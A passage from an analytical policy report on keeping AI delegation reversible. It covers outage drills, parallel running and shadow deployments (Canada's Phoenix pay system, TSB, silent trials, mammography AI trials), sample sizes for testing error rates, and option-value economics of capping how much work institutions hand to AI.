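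This advice is sensible, but it doesn't show how much a drill improves the response. Organisations that hold drills probably also have better backups and more careful managers. To separate these effects, an agency with 40 offices could draw lots to decide which ones hold drills each quarter, then switch off the system in all of them on the same unannounced day.

After the British air traffic failure, NATS concluded that its staff had followed procedures, but that calling the software's supplier sooner would probably have shortened the outage. It recommended a single list of suppliers' emergency contacts and clearer guidance on when to call them. A drill that continued until someone had fixed a simulated fault could have revealed the need for both with a few hours' work.

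Drills cost much less than a large standing reserve. Hiring another 276 people to keep 40 per cent of the office's service going during an outage would cost €13.8 million a year, at €50,000 each. In a three-day outage they would settle about 34,800 more cases. With one such outage every five years, the office would pay nearly €2,000 for each case it saved from delay. That is far too much for a routine form, though perhaps not for an emergency payment that keeps someone housed. The reserve becomes affordable if its members have other useful work, such as hearing appeals or checking samples of the system's decisions, which would also keep them in practice.

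A regulator could therefore base the required fallback capacity on the number of urgent cases instead of the whole caseload. If 10 per cent of the 50,000 cases are urgent, the office's 200 people can settle all 5,000 and have time for another 3,400. They would need a way to identify the urgent cases without the system, such as a list printed every evening.

### Taking a function back for good

An institution's success in working manually during an outage is weak evidence that it could give up automation permanently. For a few days, staff can work overtime, retired employees can return, and the public will put up with delays, but few people would accept those conditions for years.

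The office would need about 1,190 trained people to settle all 50,000 cases by hand. If each experienced person can train one newcomer a year while still doing a full day's work, and nobody leaves, the staff can double every year. At that rate, 200 people would become 1,600 after three years. An office that had kept only eight people would need eight years to have enough. Both estimates are optimistic, because teaching takes time away from cases and some trainees will quit. The office would also have to find hundreds of people willing to train for a job that has already been automated once.

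Some of the skills that made manual work possible in these cases will also disappear. The pensioners who helped Norsk Hydro had learned theirs before the machines were automated, and later retirees will not have them unless the company trains people to run the machines by hand. An institution may therefore pass an outage test in the first years after automating and fail the same test a decade later, even if its software and written plan have not changed. A regulator that relies on fallback capacity has to repeat the test and should also ask how many people the institution has trained since the last one.

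The outages in these cases were also easy to notice, because customers had no electricity, flights didn't leave and screens went blank. If a system refuses valid claims, the office has to discover the fault and decide to switch the system off before any fallback plan begins.

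## Running the old and the new process side by side

An office can run an AI system on live cases while people still decide them, and so find many of its faults before depending on it. There are several ways to do this, which differ in whose output takes effect and who suffers when the new system makes a mistake.

Parallel running means operating the old and the new process on the same cases for a period before retiring the old one. Staff compare the two results and resolve any differences before issuing anything. In a shadow deployment, an automated system also works on live cases, but the office records its outputs without acting on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. In a pilot project, the new system makes real decisions, but only for a limited group. In a phased replacement, it takes over one group after another until it has fully replaced the old process.

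| Arrangement | Whose output takes effect | Who bears the new system's errors | How it can act as a brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | The result staff settle on after comparing both | Mostly the office, which pays to resolve the differences | The old process stays until the results agree closely enough |
| Shadow deployment | The old process's | Nobody outside the office | The system decides nothing until its recorded outputs pass |
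| Pilot project | The new system's, for the pilot group | The pilot group | No other group moves until the pilot passes |
| Phased replacement | The new system's, for groups that have moved | Everyone who has moved so far | The next group waits until the last one is stable |

A robotaxi trial with a safety driver is a pilot in this sense, since the car's mistakes can harm other road users if the driver reacts too late. None of the four slows adoption unless somebody sets the pass mark in advance and can stop the switch to the new process if the system misses it.

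### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2016 Canada's federal government replaced its 40-year-old payroll system with Phoenix, software that used no AI. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the old system paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The government expected to save about $70 million a year, mainly by replacing about 1,200 pay advisers with 460 at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

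The department in charge had planned to try Phoenix in one department first. It called this a pilot, but the old system would have kept processing pay, so it was closer to a shadow deployment. Phoenix had major defects, which were the best reason to hold the test, but in June 2015 the project's executives cancelled it because of those defects and because rescheduling it would have delayed the launch.

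The auditors later checked 111 of the 984 functions that Phoenix was supposed to have at launch. Thirty were missing, and a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests and the department had not retested them. On 11 February 2016 the consultancy Gartner recommended starting with departments whose pay was simple and running both systems in parallel. Thirteen days later the executives launched Phoenix in 34 departments without considering this advice. The other 67 followed in April.

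By then parallel running would have been difficult anyway. Officials had told deputy ministers in January that they lacked the money and the pay advisers to keep the old system going. Many experienced advisers had not moved to Miramichi, and their replacements could handle only about 150 employees' files each, compared with 184 per adviser before the reorganisation. The government had dismantled the old process before testing the new one. A rule that keeps an old process running until its successor passes a test therefore has to retain the staff who operate it as well as the computers.

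In April 2017, 51 per cent of employees had an error in their pay, up from 30 per cent a year earlier. Parallel running would probably have exposed the missing functions, such as retroactive pay. Comparing payslips alone would not have shown that the advisers could not cope with the volume of requests. The advisers would also have had to process a full load of real requests in Phoenix during the parallel run.

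Canada is testing Phoenix's replacement, Dayforce, more carefully. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) describes two rounds of tests, starting in November 2025 and April 2026, that compare Dayforce's results with Phoenix's for the same employees and pay periods. Under a later document with the same title, Dayforce can go live only if such a comparison is accurate over several pay periods. It also sets out plans for a pilot with three organisations in 2027 and a way to return to the old system.

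The weak point in comparing the two systems is that Phoenix, the benchmark, makes mistakes. The government puts its accuracy at 98.8 per cent, so when the systems disagree, Dayforce will sometimes be right. When both use the same wrong record, they will agree on the wrong amount. This could happen often, because more than 233,000 pay transactions were still waiting for attention in September 2025. The Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* warns that existing errors could carry over into Dayforce.

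### TSB's single weekend

In 2018 the British bank TSB moved to a new computer platform, making most of the move in a single April weekend. Regulators later fined it over the move. TSB had about 5.2 million customers and no way to return to the old platform, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). The new platform ran on two data centres at the same time, so that one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but in the weeks before the move it accepted its supplier's proposal to test only one. After the move, faults in how the two centres worked together cut customers off from internet and mobile banking.

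TSB had moved some services earlier, which gave it a small pilot. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) criticises the bank's audit of these services for not making clear that they were technically simpler than the rest and depended on a less complex chain of suppliers. A benefits office would make the same mistake if it tested its system on claims from single pensioners and then extended it to families with changing incomes.

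TSB received 225,492 complaints, paid £32.7 million in redress over the following year and did not return to normal until December. In its crisis exercises, TSB had assumed that staff would fix any incident within a few days.

A pass mark also needs a definition of failure. Tech Monitor reports that TSB counted 4,396 defects and considered only 98 of them relevant to the migration. The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failed migration, replied that the bank had wrongly excluded major categories of defect. People will argue even harder about what counts as a defect before a launch, when a manager's deadline depends on the number.

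### A test that the regulator judges

American banks face a stricter rule when they want to calculate their capital requirements with their own risk models. The eCFR's *Qualification process*, in its version for national banks, requires a bank to first complete a parallel run of at least four consecutive quarters. Each quarter the bank reports its capital ratios under both its own models and the general method, but only the general method determines its minimum, so the parallel run is effectively a shadow deployment.

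The regulator decides whether the bank has passed, and because the quarters must be consecutive, a bad quarter restarts the count. After a bank passed, its requirement could originally fall only in steps, to no less than 95, then 90, then 85 per cent of the result under the old method, according to a statement by the OCC (2008), the regulator of national banks. Regulators did not let the first eight banking groups finish their parallel runs until February 2014, almost six years after the rule took effect.

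Phoenix's executives were responsible for the schedule and the budget and also decided when to launch. The bank rule separates these two roles, but under it a model that predicts loan losses can pass four good quarters without being tested in a recession.

### Silent trials and mammograms

Silent trials often reveal that a system that worked well on old data fails on new patients. Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran one at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, on a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction. In development, the model had ranked an affected infant above an unaffected one about 90 per cent of the time. In the silent trial this fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the format of the images had all changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the figure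 was between 85 and 91 per cent. The bad predictions harmed no children because the doctors never saw them.

Breast screening allows a closer comparison, because in much of Europe two radiologists read every mammogram. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, an AI system also read each mammogram, and a case went to a joint discussion if any of the three readers flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI system would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. Adding the AI system posed little risk to the women, because it could add a case to the discussion but could not remove one that a radiologist had flagged.

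The design did not show how a radiologist would read if the second reader really were a machine. Another Swedish trial, MASAI, came closer to showing this by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the system assigned most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and the radiologists saw its assessment. They did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading. But the women in this group bore the risk of the system's mistakes. To find out whether it had missed cancers, the researchers had to wait about two years and count the tumours that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI group did not fare much worse.

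### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a system makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of seeing n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean run, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to

p = 3 / n

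because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the benefits office's 60,000 claims a year.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Just over a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Two and a half weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Six months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Five years |

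A single serious error raises the number of cases needed to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000. Requiring no serious errors would also fail many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one serious error in 30,000 cases. The office could instead run 100,000 cases and allow up to four serious errors. That would give at least the same assurance, and the good system would almost certainly pass, but it would take 20 months.

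These numbers hold only if somebody recognises every serious error. If reviewers notice only half of them, the office needs twice as many cases. Reviewers who look only at cases where the system and the officer disagree will miss any error that both made. If errors are found through appeals that take two years, the office won't know whether the last of the 30,000 cases contained one until two years after the run ends.

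Rare kinds of cases are harder to test. If one claim in 1,000 comes from somebody who has worked abroad, a run of 30,000 claims contains about 30 such cases. Even if the system gets all 30 right, the office can only rule out an error rate above about 10 per cent for that group. It could add old files of the same kind to the test, if the developer had not already used them to train the system.

The rule also fails when claims are not independent or conditions change. One misread regulation can affect thousands of claims at once, and a six-month run may end just before the annual change in benefit rates. Each update to the system restarts the count, at least for whatever the update altered. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, the office sees only 15,000 claims per version and can never rule out error rates below 1 in 5,000. A regulator that wanted stronger evidence would have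 to limit how often the vendor may change the model, or accept a shorter test for updates that are shown to leave most decisions unchanged.

### What a side-by-side test cannot reveal

Some effects appear only once people rely on the system. Officers in a shadow deployment never see its recommendations, so the test can't measure how often they would accept a wrong one. Parallel running reveals a little more, because staff see both results, but they also know that somebody will compare the two. They may read a file less carefully once the system is the only check on them, or they are the only check on it.

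People affected by a system's decisions can also change their behavior in response. During a shadow deployment, the system's approval of a claim pays nothing, so nobody gains by learning which phrases lead to approval. Once the system decides alone, claimants' advisers will share what works and fraudsters will submit trial applications. A system can therefore pass a fair test on honest claims and then perform worse without any change to its software.

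A shadow deployment also leaves some of the system's decisions without an outcome. If a loan officer refuses a loan that the model would have granted, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid. The bank can learn this only by granting some of those loans, which turns the test into a pilot with real losses.

The test also cannot measure how much skill officers lose after the switch. While the benefits office runs both processes, its officers still decide every claim, so they are as practised as they will ever be. A drill on the last day of the run would measure the office's ability to return to the old process when that ability is at its peak.

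### The cost of two processes and the pressure to stop

At the benefits office, officers' time costs about €107 a claim, so having them decide all 30,000 claims over six months costs €3.2 million. This is a delayed saving, because the office was already paying these officers. The extra expense comes from comparing the answers and keeping two sets of software, licences and records up to date. Running the old pay system for another year would have delayed about $70 million in savings for Canada, whereas the failure of its replacement, Phoenix, cost the government hundreds of millions, according to the Auditor General of Canada.

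Managers pay for a longer test every month, while the failure it might prevent is uncertain and may harm somebody else. Deadlines can also push them to cut testing short. TSB moved to its new platform in 2018, although its contract let it use the old one until 2024. In September 2017, within nine days of deciding that its plan needed redoing and before it had finished the new one, it publicly announced that it would move in early 2018. The FCA found that tests meant to run in sequence overlapped or changed in scope, and that testing ended only the day before the decision to go ahead.

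Bad news may not reach the people who decide. TSB's former chief executive, Paul Pester, told the BBC that he and the board would never have gone ahead if they had known that only one data centre had been tested. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the bank's IT staff had informally agreed to this and had not seen it as a risk to report.

The Canadian government is again under pressure to shorten the time it runs two pay systems, despite what it learned from Phoenix. In January 2026 it cut about three years from the schedule for moving departments to Dayforce, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running both systems for so long. It acknowledges that the shorter schedule brings its own risks. The decision may still be sensible, since two half-used systems can produce errors that neither would produce alone, but there is a danger that the test periods will shrink along with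 the rest of the schedule.

A legislature could reduce the pressure by requiring an institution to set aside money for the whole parallel run before signing the contract for the new system. It could also, as the bank rule does, give the decision to retire the old process to somebody whose bonus and budget do not depend on the retirement date.

### Keeping a random share with people

A time-limited test ends just when reliance, strategic behaviour and loss of skill begin. The alternative is permanent partial duplication, in which people keep deciding a random share of cases and the system's answers to the same cases are recorded for comparison. These cases provide a benchmark for the system and practice for the staff. Unlike a reserve of hard cases, a random sample includes the ordinary cases that trainees need and where most errors would occur.

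If the benefits office kept 5 per cent of claims with people, officers would decide 3,000 a year, which is full-time work for five of them and costs about €320,000. Six months of full duplication costs €3.2 million, enough to pay for ten years of the sample. The full run can rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 before anybody depends on the system. The sample can rule out only 1 in 1,000 in any one year, but it continues through every update and change in the law. Economists who study beta testing, or limited trials before release, mostly analyse checks made before anybody depends on the system, like the full run.

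The rule of three also gives the speed at which a sample finds a new fault. If people decide a random share s of cases, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one error has fallen into the sample by the time the system has made about

3 / s

errors in total. With a 5 per cent sample this is 60 errors, and with a 10 per cent sample 30, whatever the caseload. A faulty update that wrongly refused 2 per cent of claims would produce 60 errors at the benefits office in about two and a half weeks. Without the sample, the office might wait for the first successful appeal. One odd case won't always convince managers that the system is at fault, so in practice the alarm will come somewhat later.

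Deciding 5 per cent of claims by the old process gives officers little practice. The work would occupy three trainees and two experienced colleagues, but if the office spread it over 30 officers, each would decide only 100 claims a year, or two a week. Nobody has measured whether that is enough to keep an officer competent, or whether the AI-free days that Park and colleagues simulated would be. If two claims a week are too few, the officers' decisions will get worse, and the system will seem to improve by comparison. An expert panel should therefore re-examine some of the cases where the officers and the system disagree, without knowing which of them made each decision.

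Keeping a sample of cases on the old process can also be unfair. When the AI system is better than the staff, the people in the sample get worse decisions for the sake of everybody else. In the MASAI trial, women with ordinary double reading had 1.4 fewer cancers found per 1,000, although some of the extra cancers in the AI group may never have become dangerous. A hospital would find it hard to justify leaving a random 5 per cent of women without the better method indefinitely. It could instead have radiologists record their own judgement before they see the AI system's reading, as some departments already do, and act on both. The patient then benefits from the AI system, and the hospital still has an independent human judgement to compare with it.

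## The option-value argument for keeping delegation reversible

If the benefits office has people handle part of its caseload, it pays their salaries every year, even in years when its AI system makes no serious mistakes. In return, the officers stay in practice and can cover part of an outage. Economists offer another reason to keep them, called option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. The office doesn't yet know whether handing the whole caseload to AI would be a mistake, and it can put off the decision while it still has enough officers.

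The argument comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) analysed choices such as whether to develop wild land when nobody knows how much people will later value it untouched. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it. A planner who expects to learn more about the land's value should therefore be more reluctant to build now than one who ignores the chance of learning. This holds even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value".

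Applied to delegation, the argument has five premises:

1. Full delegation might be harmful, but nobody is sure.
2. Full delegation is hard to undo.
3. Waiting yields information about the harm.
4. The institution would act on that information.
5. Waiting costs less than the option is worth.

### A two-period example

Suppose full delegation earns €10 million in each of two periods, counting the effects on everyone. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case it costs €50 million in the second period unless the institution has taken the work back. Delegating half the work earns or costs half as much, and the institution can always reverse it.

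If the institution delegates everything at once and can't go back, its expected result is

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 8

Now suppose that a cap holds it to half delegation in the first period, and that waiting reveals the truth. It then moves to full delegation if the system is harmless and stops using it otherwise:

5 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 13

The cap causes a loss of 5 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 10 in the second. The table shows how the comparison changes with the assumptions.

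| Assumption | Half first | Full at once |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth, and full delegation is irreversible | 13 | 8 |
| As above, but full delegation is reversible too | 13 | 18 |
| As in the first row, but only full use reveals the harm | 5 | 8 |
| As in the first row, but the institution never pulls back from half delegation | 8 | 8 |
| As in the first row, but the chance of harm is 5 per cent | 14.5 | 17 |

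If only full use reveals the harm, the capped institution learns nothing before the second period. Full delegation would then lose 2 on average, so the institution does best to stop with the 5 it has earned. The information is therefore worth 8 (13 minus 5) to an institution that has waited. This quasi-option value turns the cap's disadvantage of 3 into an advantage of 5.

A complete ban in the first period would yield nothing in that period and 8 on average in the second, which is no better than full delegation from the start. Even when all five premises hold, option value may support partial use but not a ban.

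### How uncertain and how irreversible

If the chance of harm is p, full delegation yields 20 − 60p and the cap yields 15 − 10p, so the cap is better only if p is above 10 per cent. Nobody has measured this chance for any kind of office work. A regulator that was certain of the harm wouldn't need the option-value argument, because it could forbid full delegation.

Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. Suppose an institution that has delegated everything has a probability η of being unable to take the work back in time. Full delegation then yields 18 − 10η, and the cap is better only if η is above one half. Institutions such as Norsk Hydro have recovered from outages, but an office with only eight officers left might need eight years or more to return to manual work permanently.

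Rules on delegation are easier to reverse than their effects on people. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, observes that giving a task back to a person doesn't immediately restore the skill it takes. He distinguishes this loss of skill from a loss of effort. Reviewers may stop checking a reliable system because they rarely find anything, even though they still know how to check it. Better incentives may bring back their effort, but people who have lost the skill need practice or retraining. To learn how reversible delegation is, an inspector should therefore test reviewers when they have a strong reason to try.

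Heydari also says keeping a human skill is more valuable when the skill is expensive to reacquire, hard to replace, or especially useful if the AI fails or circumstances change. A skill has option value only if it lets people respond usefully to what happens, so greater uncertainty alone doesn't make it more valuable to keep. An officer's ability to decide claims from the file meets this condition, but a former typist's ability to operate a typewriter probably doesn't, even if the future of word processing is very uncertain.

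The point at which delegation becomes hard to undo matters for setting the cap. If the office could recover from 80 per cent delegation almost as easily as from 40, a 40 per cent cap would give up savings without keeping many more choices open. The original option-value argument compared developing land with leaving it alone. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of its conclusions need changing when the decision-maker can choose any level of development in between.

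### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors. If this disaster happens, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the harms only by waiting, no matter how widely it uses the technology.

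Before any disaster, it is best for society that a sector switch only if

current gain > chance of a disaster × its arrival rate × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

The arrival rate is how quickly the disaster would happen, if one is coming. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so more sectors should adopt the technology over time, starting with those that would suffer least. If a sector could always switch back, the right-hand side would be zero and the sector should adopt the technology as soon as that was profitable.

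In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it and would suffer continuing damage of one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. At 3.8 per cent it takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

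These periods are so long partly because the model assumes large damage and slow learning. Twenty years without a disaster would lower its estimated chance only from 20 to about 8 per cent. A one-year pause would have about a 5 per cent chance of revealing a disaster that was on its way. Acemoglu and Lensman say that the right values are hugely uncertain, and that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Their model supports gradual adoption under the conditions they state, and the 40 years is not a forecast or a target.

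For an office, the most doubtful assumption is that using the system doesn't affect learning. While the office waits, it can learn something from appeals on past claims, but not about a kind of claim that the system has never handled.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm is discovered only through use. In his model, if a technology is harmful, the probability of discovering the harm in the first period equals the scale of use, rising from zero with no use to one with full use.

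Let b be the benefit per period at full scale, d the damage if the technology is harmful, p the chance that it is, and δ the weight of the second period relative to the first. If adoption is reversible, society should adopt fully at once when

p < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

With b = 10, d = 60 and equal weight on both periods, this limit is 29 per cent. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below b/d, or 17 per cent. At a 25 per cent chance of harm, full adoption loses 5 on average in the first period but gains 7.5 on average in the second, because society continues only if it has found no harm. Adoption is therefore worthwhile at this level of risk only because society can learn from the first period.

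Irreversible adoption calls for more care, because society has to live with whatever it adopted in the first period. The best first-period scale is then

x = 1/2 + (b − pd) / (2δp(d − b))

This formula applies when the result lies between 0 and 1 and the expected outcome is better than never adopting. Both formulas differ slightly from those printed in the January 2024 draft, but they follow from its payoff equations. The table uses the same numbers as before.

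| Chance of harm | Best first scale without learning | With learning, reversible | With learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| 18% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learning by doing makes an optimist more careful about irreversible adoption and can give a mild pessimist a reason to start. It justifies adoption at an intermediate scale only when the chance of harm is between about 9 and 19 per cent. A regulator using this model to set a cap would therefore need to know the chance of harm to within a few percentage points.

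Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning "lab learning", because it doesn't need real adoption. Laboratories work well when a product behaves the same way outside them, as a building material usually does. They are worse at predicting how people will respond. Gans gives the example of AI in schools, which might weaken students' motivation at first but later give them new ways to learn. A shadow deployment has the same limitation.

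If an office spends money on limiting harm, so that it can correct wrongful refusals quickly and cheaply, it gains less from discovering them early through wide use. In Gans's model with reversible adoption, reducing the possible damage therefore weakens the case for adopting faster in order to learn. But it also makes wide use less harmful, so the office should not necessarily use the system less overall.

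### Testing on a small scale first

Between doing nothing and full use lies a limited trial. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask how a regulator should use such trials when developers are more optimistic than society about the harm. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. In its two-period model, a trial with n users gives information with probability

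(n/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users needed for certainty and α is less than 1, so the first users reveal more than later ones. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 100 users has a 10 per cent chance of yielding information, and one with 2,500 users has a 50 per cent chance.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the best policy is to allow full release when the expected harm is low. When it is high, the regulator limits the number of users in the first period, then approves or withdraws the system depending on the results. They show that this policy achieves the best outcome for society, judged by the regulator's beliefs about the harm. If those beliefs are wrong, it can hold back a useful system.

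The policy depends on being able to withdraw the system after the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which only the first period counts. The regulator should then allow the release if its expected benefits at least equal its expected harm, and forbid it otherwise. Their result therefore supports a trial that an office can end, but does not directly support partially capping delegation that the office cannot undo.

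They see a real example in Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. When they first presented their paper, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a release to learn about risks to society. The project shows that a company may do so voluntarily. But it limited who could use the model, and those users could still delegate as much work to it as they liked.

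These assumptions about learning can be compared in the two-period example. Suppose half delegation has a chance r of revealing an existing harm. If r is above 0.2, the cap yields

3 + 10r

and beats full delegation's 8 only if r is above one half. Under Gans's assumption, half the use gives half the chance of discovery, so the two do equally well. In Guerreiro and colleagues' formula with α at 0.5, half the use gives a 71 per cent chance even if certainty requires the whole population. The cap then yields about 10 and is better.

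A cap is therefore more useful for harms that appear early and at small scale. A system that misreads a rule about foreign pensions will make that mistake within the first few thousand claims. Other harms appear only with widespread use. A shortage of experienced officers, for example, begins only when most offices have stopped training them. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit allows for learning both by use and by waiting, but a regulator that applied it would still have to judge which kinds of harm to look for.

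The institution must also compare its system with a fixed standard. Heydari gives an example in which people's performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while their performance without it falls from 80 to 70. The advantage of using AI appears to grow from 10 points to 15, although everyone is doing worse. An office that judged its system only by how far it outperformed the officers could mistake their decline for an improvement in the system.

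### Whether the institution would act

Information has no option value if nobody uses it. In the two-period example, suppose that the capped institution learns of the harm but pulls back only with probability q, and otherwise stays at half delegation. The cap's advantage over full delegation shrinks from 5 to

5q

If an institution that ignores the warning goes on to full delegation, the cap's advantage over immediate full delegation is 10q − 5. The cap does worse if q is below one half, because the institution bears the losses from the delay and still suffers most of the harm.

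*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) cites a warning from management research that not every decision made in stages is a real option. For a real option, Adner and Levinthal (2004) required a credible right to act later, a limited possible loss and a meaningful decision to make at that point. A review clause that lets the benefits office reconsider after two years wouldn't meet these requirements if the office had already spent the savings and promised the building to another department.

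A decision to limit or reverse delegation is more credible if it is made before the results arrive. A legislature could bar the office from delegating more than half its work unless an audit finds fewer than a stated number of serious errors. If the office failed the audit, delegation would return to an earlier level by default, and managers who wanted to keep the current level would have to win a public argument for it. The legislature could still amend the rule, so this doesn't guarantee action, but managers could no longer ignore bad results simply by doing nothing.

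Some people who worry about gradual disempowerment instead want AI companies to release new systems more often, so that politicians and the public learn what AI can do while people still hold power. On this view, holding AI back from wide use may leave society unprepared for a sudden change later. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, makes a related argument about safety. Guerreiro and colleagues quote him as saying that the only way to address the risks is "to ship product and learn."

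The view gives some reason to oppose limits on access to AI. People who have used a system may be harder to mislead about it than people who have only heard about it. But awareness doesn't always lead to action. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still done too little. If wide use also makes ministries and firms dependent on AI, the public may become less able to respond to the problem even as it understands it better.

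A cap on delegation doesn't have to prevent this kind of awareness. Every officer in the benefits office could use AI daily to find rules and summarise files, and every claimant could use it to prepare an application, while people still decided a fixed share of the claims. The political argument for wider deployment conflicts with a cap mainly where people notice AI only after it has taken over the decisions.

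### Private and social option value

Firms have their own reasons to wait. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that a firm usually can't recover the money it has invested but can often delay investing until it knows more about prices and costs. The firm's gain from keeping the choice open is its private option value. If this were as large as the option's value to society, firms would adopt AI at a sensible pace without a cap.

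Tewari, who works for the investor Omega Venture Partners, applies the idea to AI in a model where a firm can deploy a system fully, run a pilot or wait. Suppose full deployment next year will cost 12. If the AI available by then is certain to be worth 10 to the firm, the option to deploy it is worth nothing. If the AI is equally likely to be worth 5 or 15, the firm can deploy it only if it turns out to be worth 15, and the option is worth 1.5 before discounting. Greater uncertainty about how good AI will become therefore makes waiting more attractive, even if the average stays the same.

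Faster progress can also delay full deployment, because a system installed today may gain only part of the later improvements. A pilot is better than waiting if what the firm learns about using AI is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari also cites Gandhi and colleagues (2026) as evidence that some firms do wait. According to his summary, they found that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after the launch of a popular AI assistant in late 2022, and they attribute this to uncertainty and the option to wait.

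But the firm in Tewari's model is waiting for a better product, and the model leaves out harm to other people and the loss of staff who could do the work. It also makes immediate deployment more attractive when the system is easy to upgrade. Being able to replace one AI system with another keeps the firm's choice of supplier open, but it does not preserve the choice between AI and people.

Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. They also sometimes adopt in the wrong order, since the sectors that could do the most harm to society may have little to lose themselves. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

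In the two-period example, a firm that receives all the earnings but bears a share s of the harm expects 18 − 10s from full delegation and 13 from starting with half. It will therefore delegate everything at once if it bears less than half of the harm. A firm that bears a fifth expects 16 from full delegation, although the expected value to society is only 8. The benefits office is in a similar position if it keeps the savings on salaries while claimants who are wrongly refused miss their rent.

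Making firms pay for all the damage would solve this problem if they judged the risk correctly. But a firm that put the chance of harm at 5 per cent instead of 20 would expect 17 from full delegation and 14.5 from starting with half, so it would delegate everything at once even with full liability. Guerreiro and colleagues reach the same conclusion for taxes on realised harm. A tax on expected harm could correct for a developer's optimism, but the regulator would need to know what the developer believed, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. They therefore prefer a limit on users. Liability also works poorly when a firm's possible losses are capped, for instance by bankruptcy.

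Loss of skill adds another kind of error. Guerreiro and colleagues extend their model to harms that users do to themselves but don't take into account, and cite evidence that heavy reliance on language models may weaken memory and engagement. The gap between what developers release and what is best for society then grows, because customers no longer hold back to avoid these harms. Managers who overlook their staff's loss of skill would likewise adopt AI too fast, even if all the resulting harm eventually fell on them.

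Acemoglu and Lensman calculate the charge that would correct a firm's incentives in each sector. The charge is proportional to the chance of being unable to switch back, so halving that chance would halve the charge. On this reasoning, an office that proved in live drills that it could take its work back would deserve a lower charge or a higher cap. Where a regulator can't set a separate charge for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from the technology until a set date and leaving the others free. Unlike a single charge for everyone, this rule can correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology.

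### When waiting is the irreversible choice

The benefits of acting early may be impossible to recover later, although the classic argument treats only building as permanent and assumes people can always undo waiting. If an AI system would have approved an urgent payment in an hour but an officer takes three weeks, the claimant may lose her home in the meantime, and adopting the system the following year won't return it. Later adoption also can't undo the delay in finding a cancer that a better system would have found earlier, or the injuries that proven robotaxis would have prevented.

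In the two-period example, the cap's advantage is 5. If delay causes lasting losses worth more than that, beyond the earnings already counted, immediate full delegation becomes the better choice. A regulator should therefore look for permanent losses from both delegation and delay before calling the slower path cautious.

The OECD notes that policies may also have irreversible costs, such as spending on equipment with only one use. The standard example is a fishing fleet. Training can be similar. Three years' salary for a new benefits officer comes to €150,000, and most of what she learns is useful only for deciding claims. If the AI system later proves safe, the money isn't all lost, since she decides claims during those years, but neither she nor the office can get back the time she might have spent learning something else.

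### When better information favours early commitment

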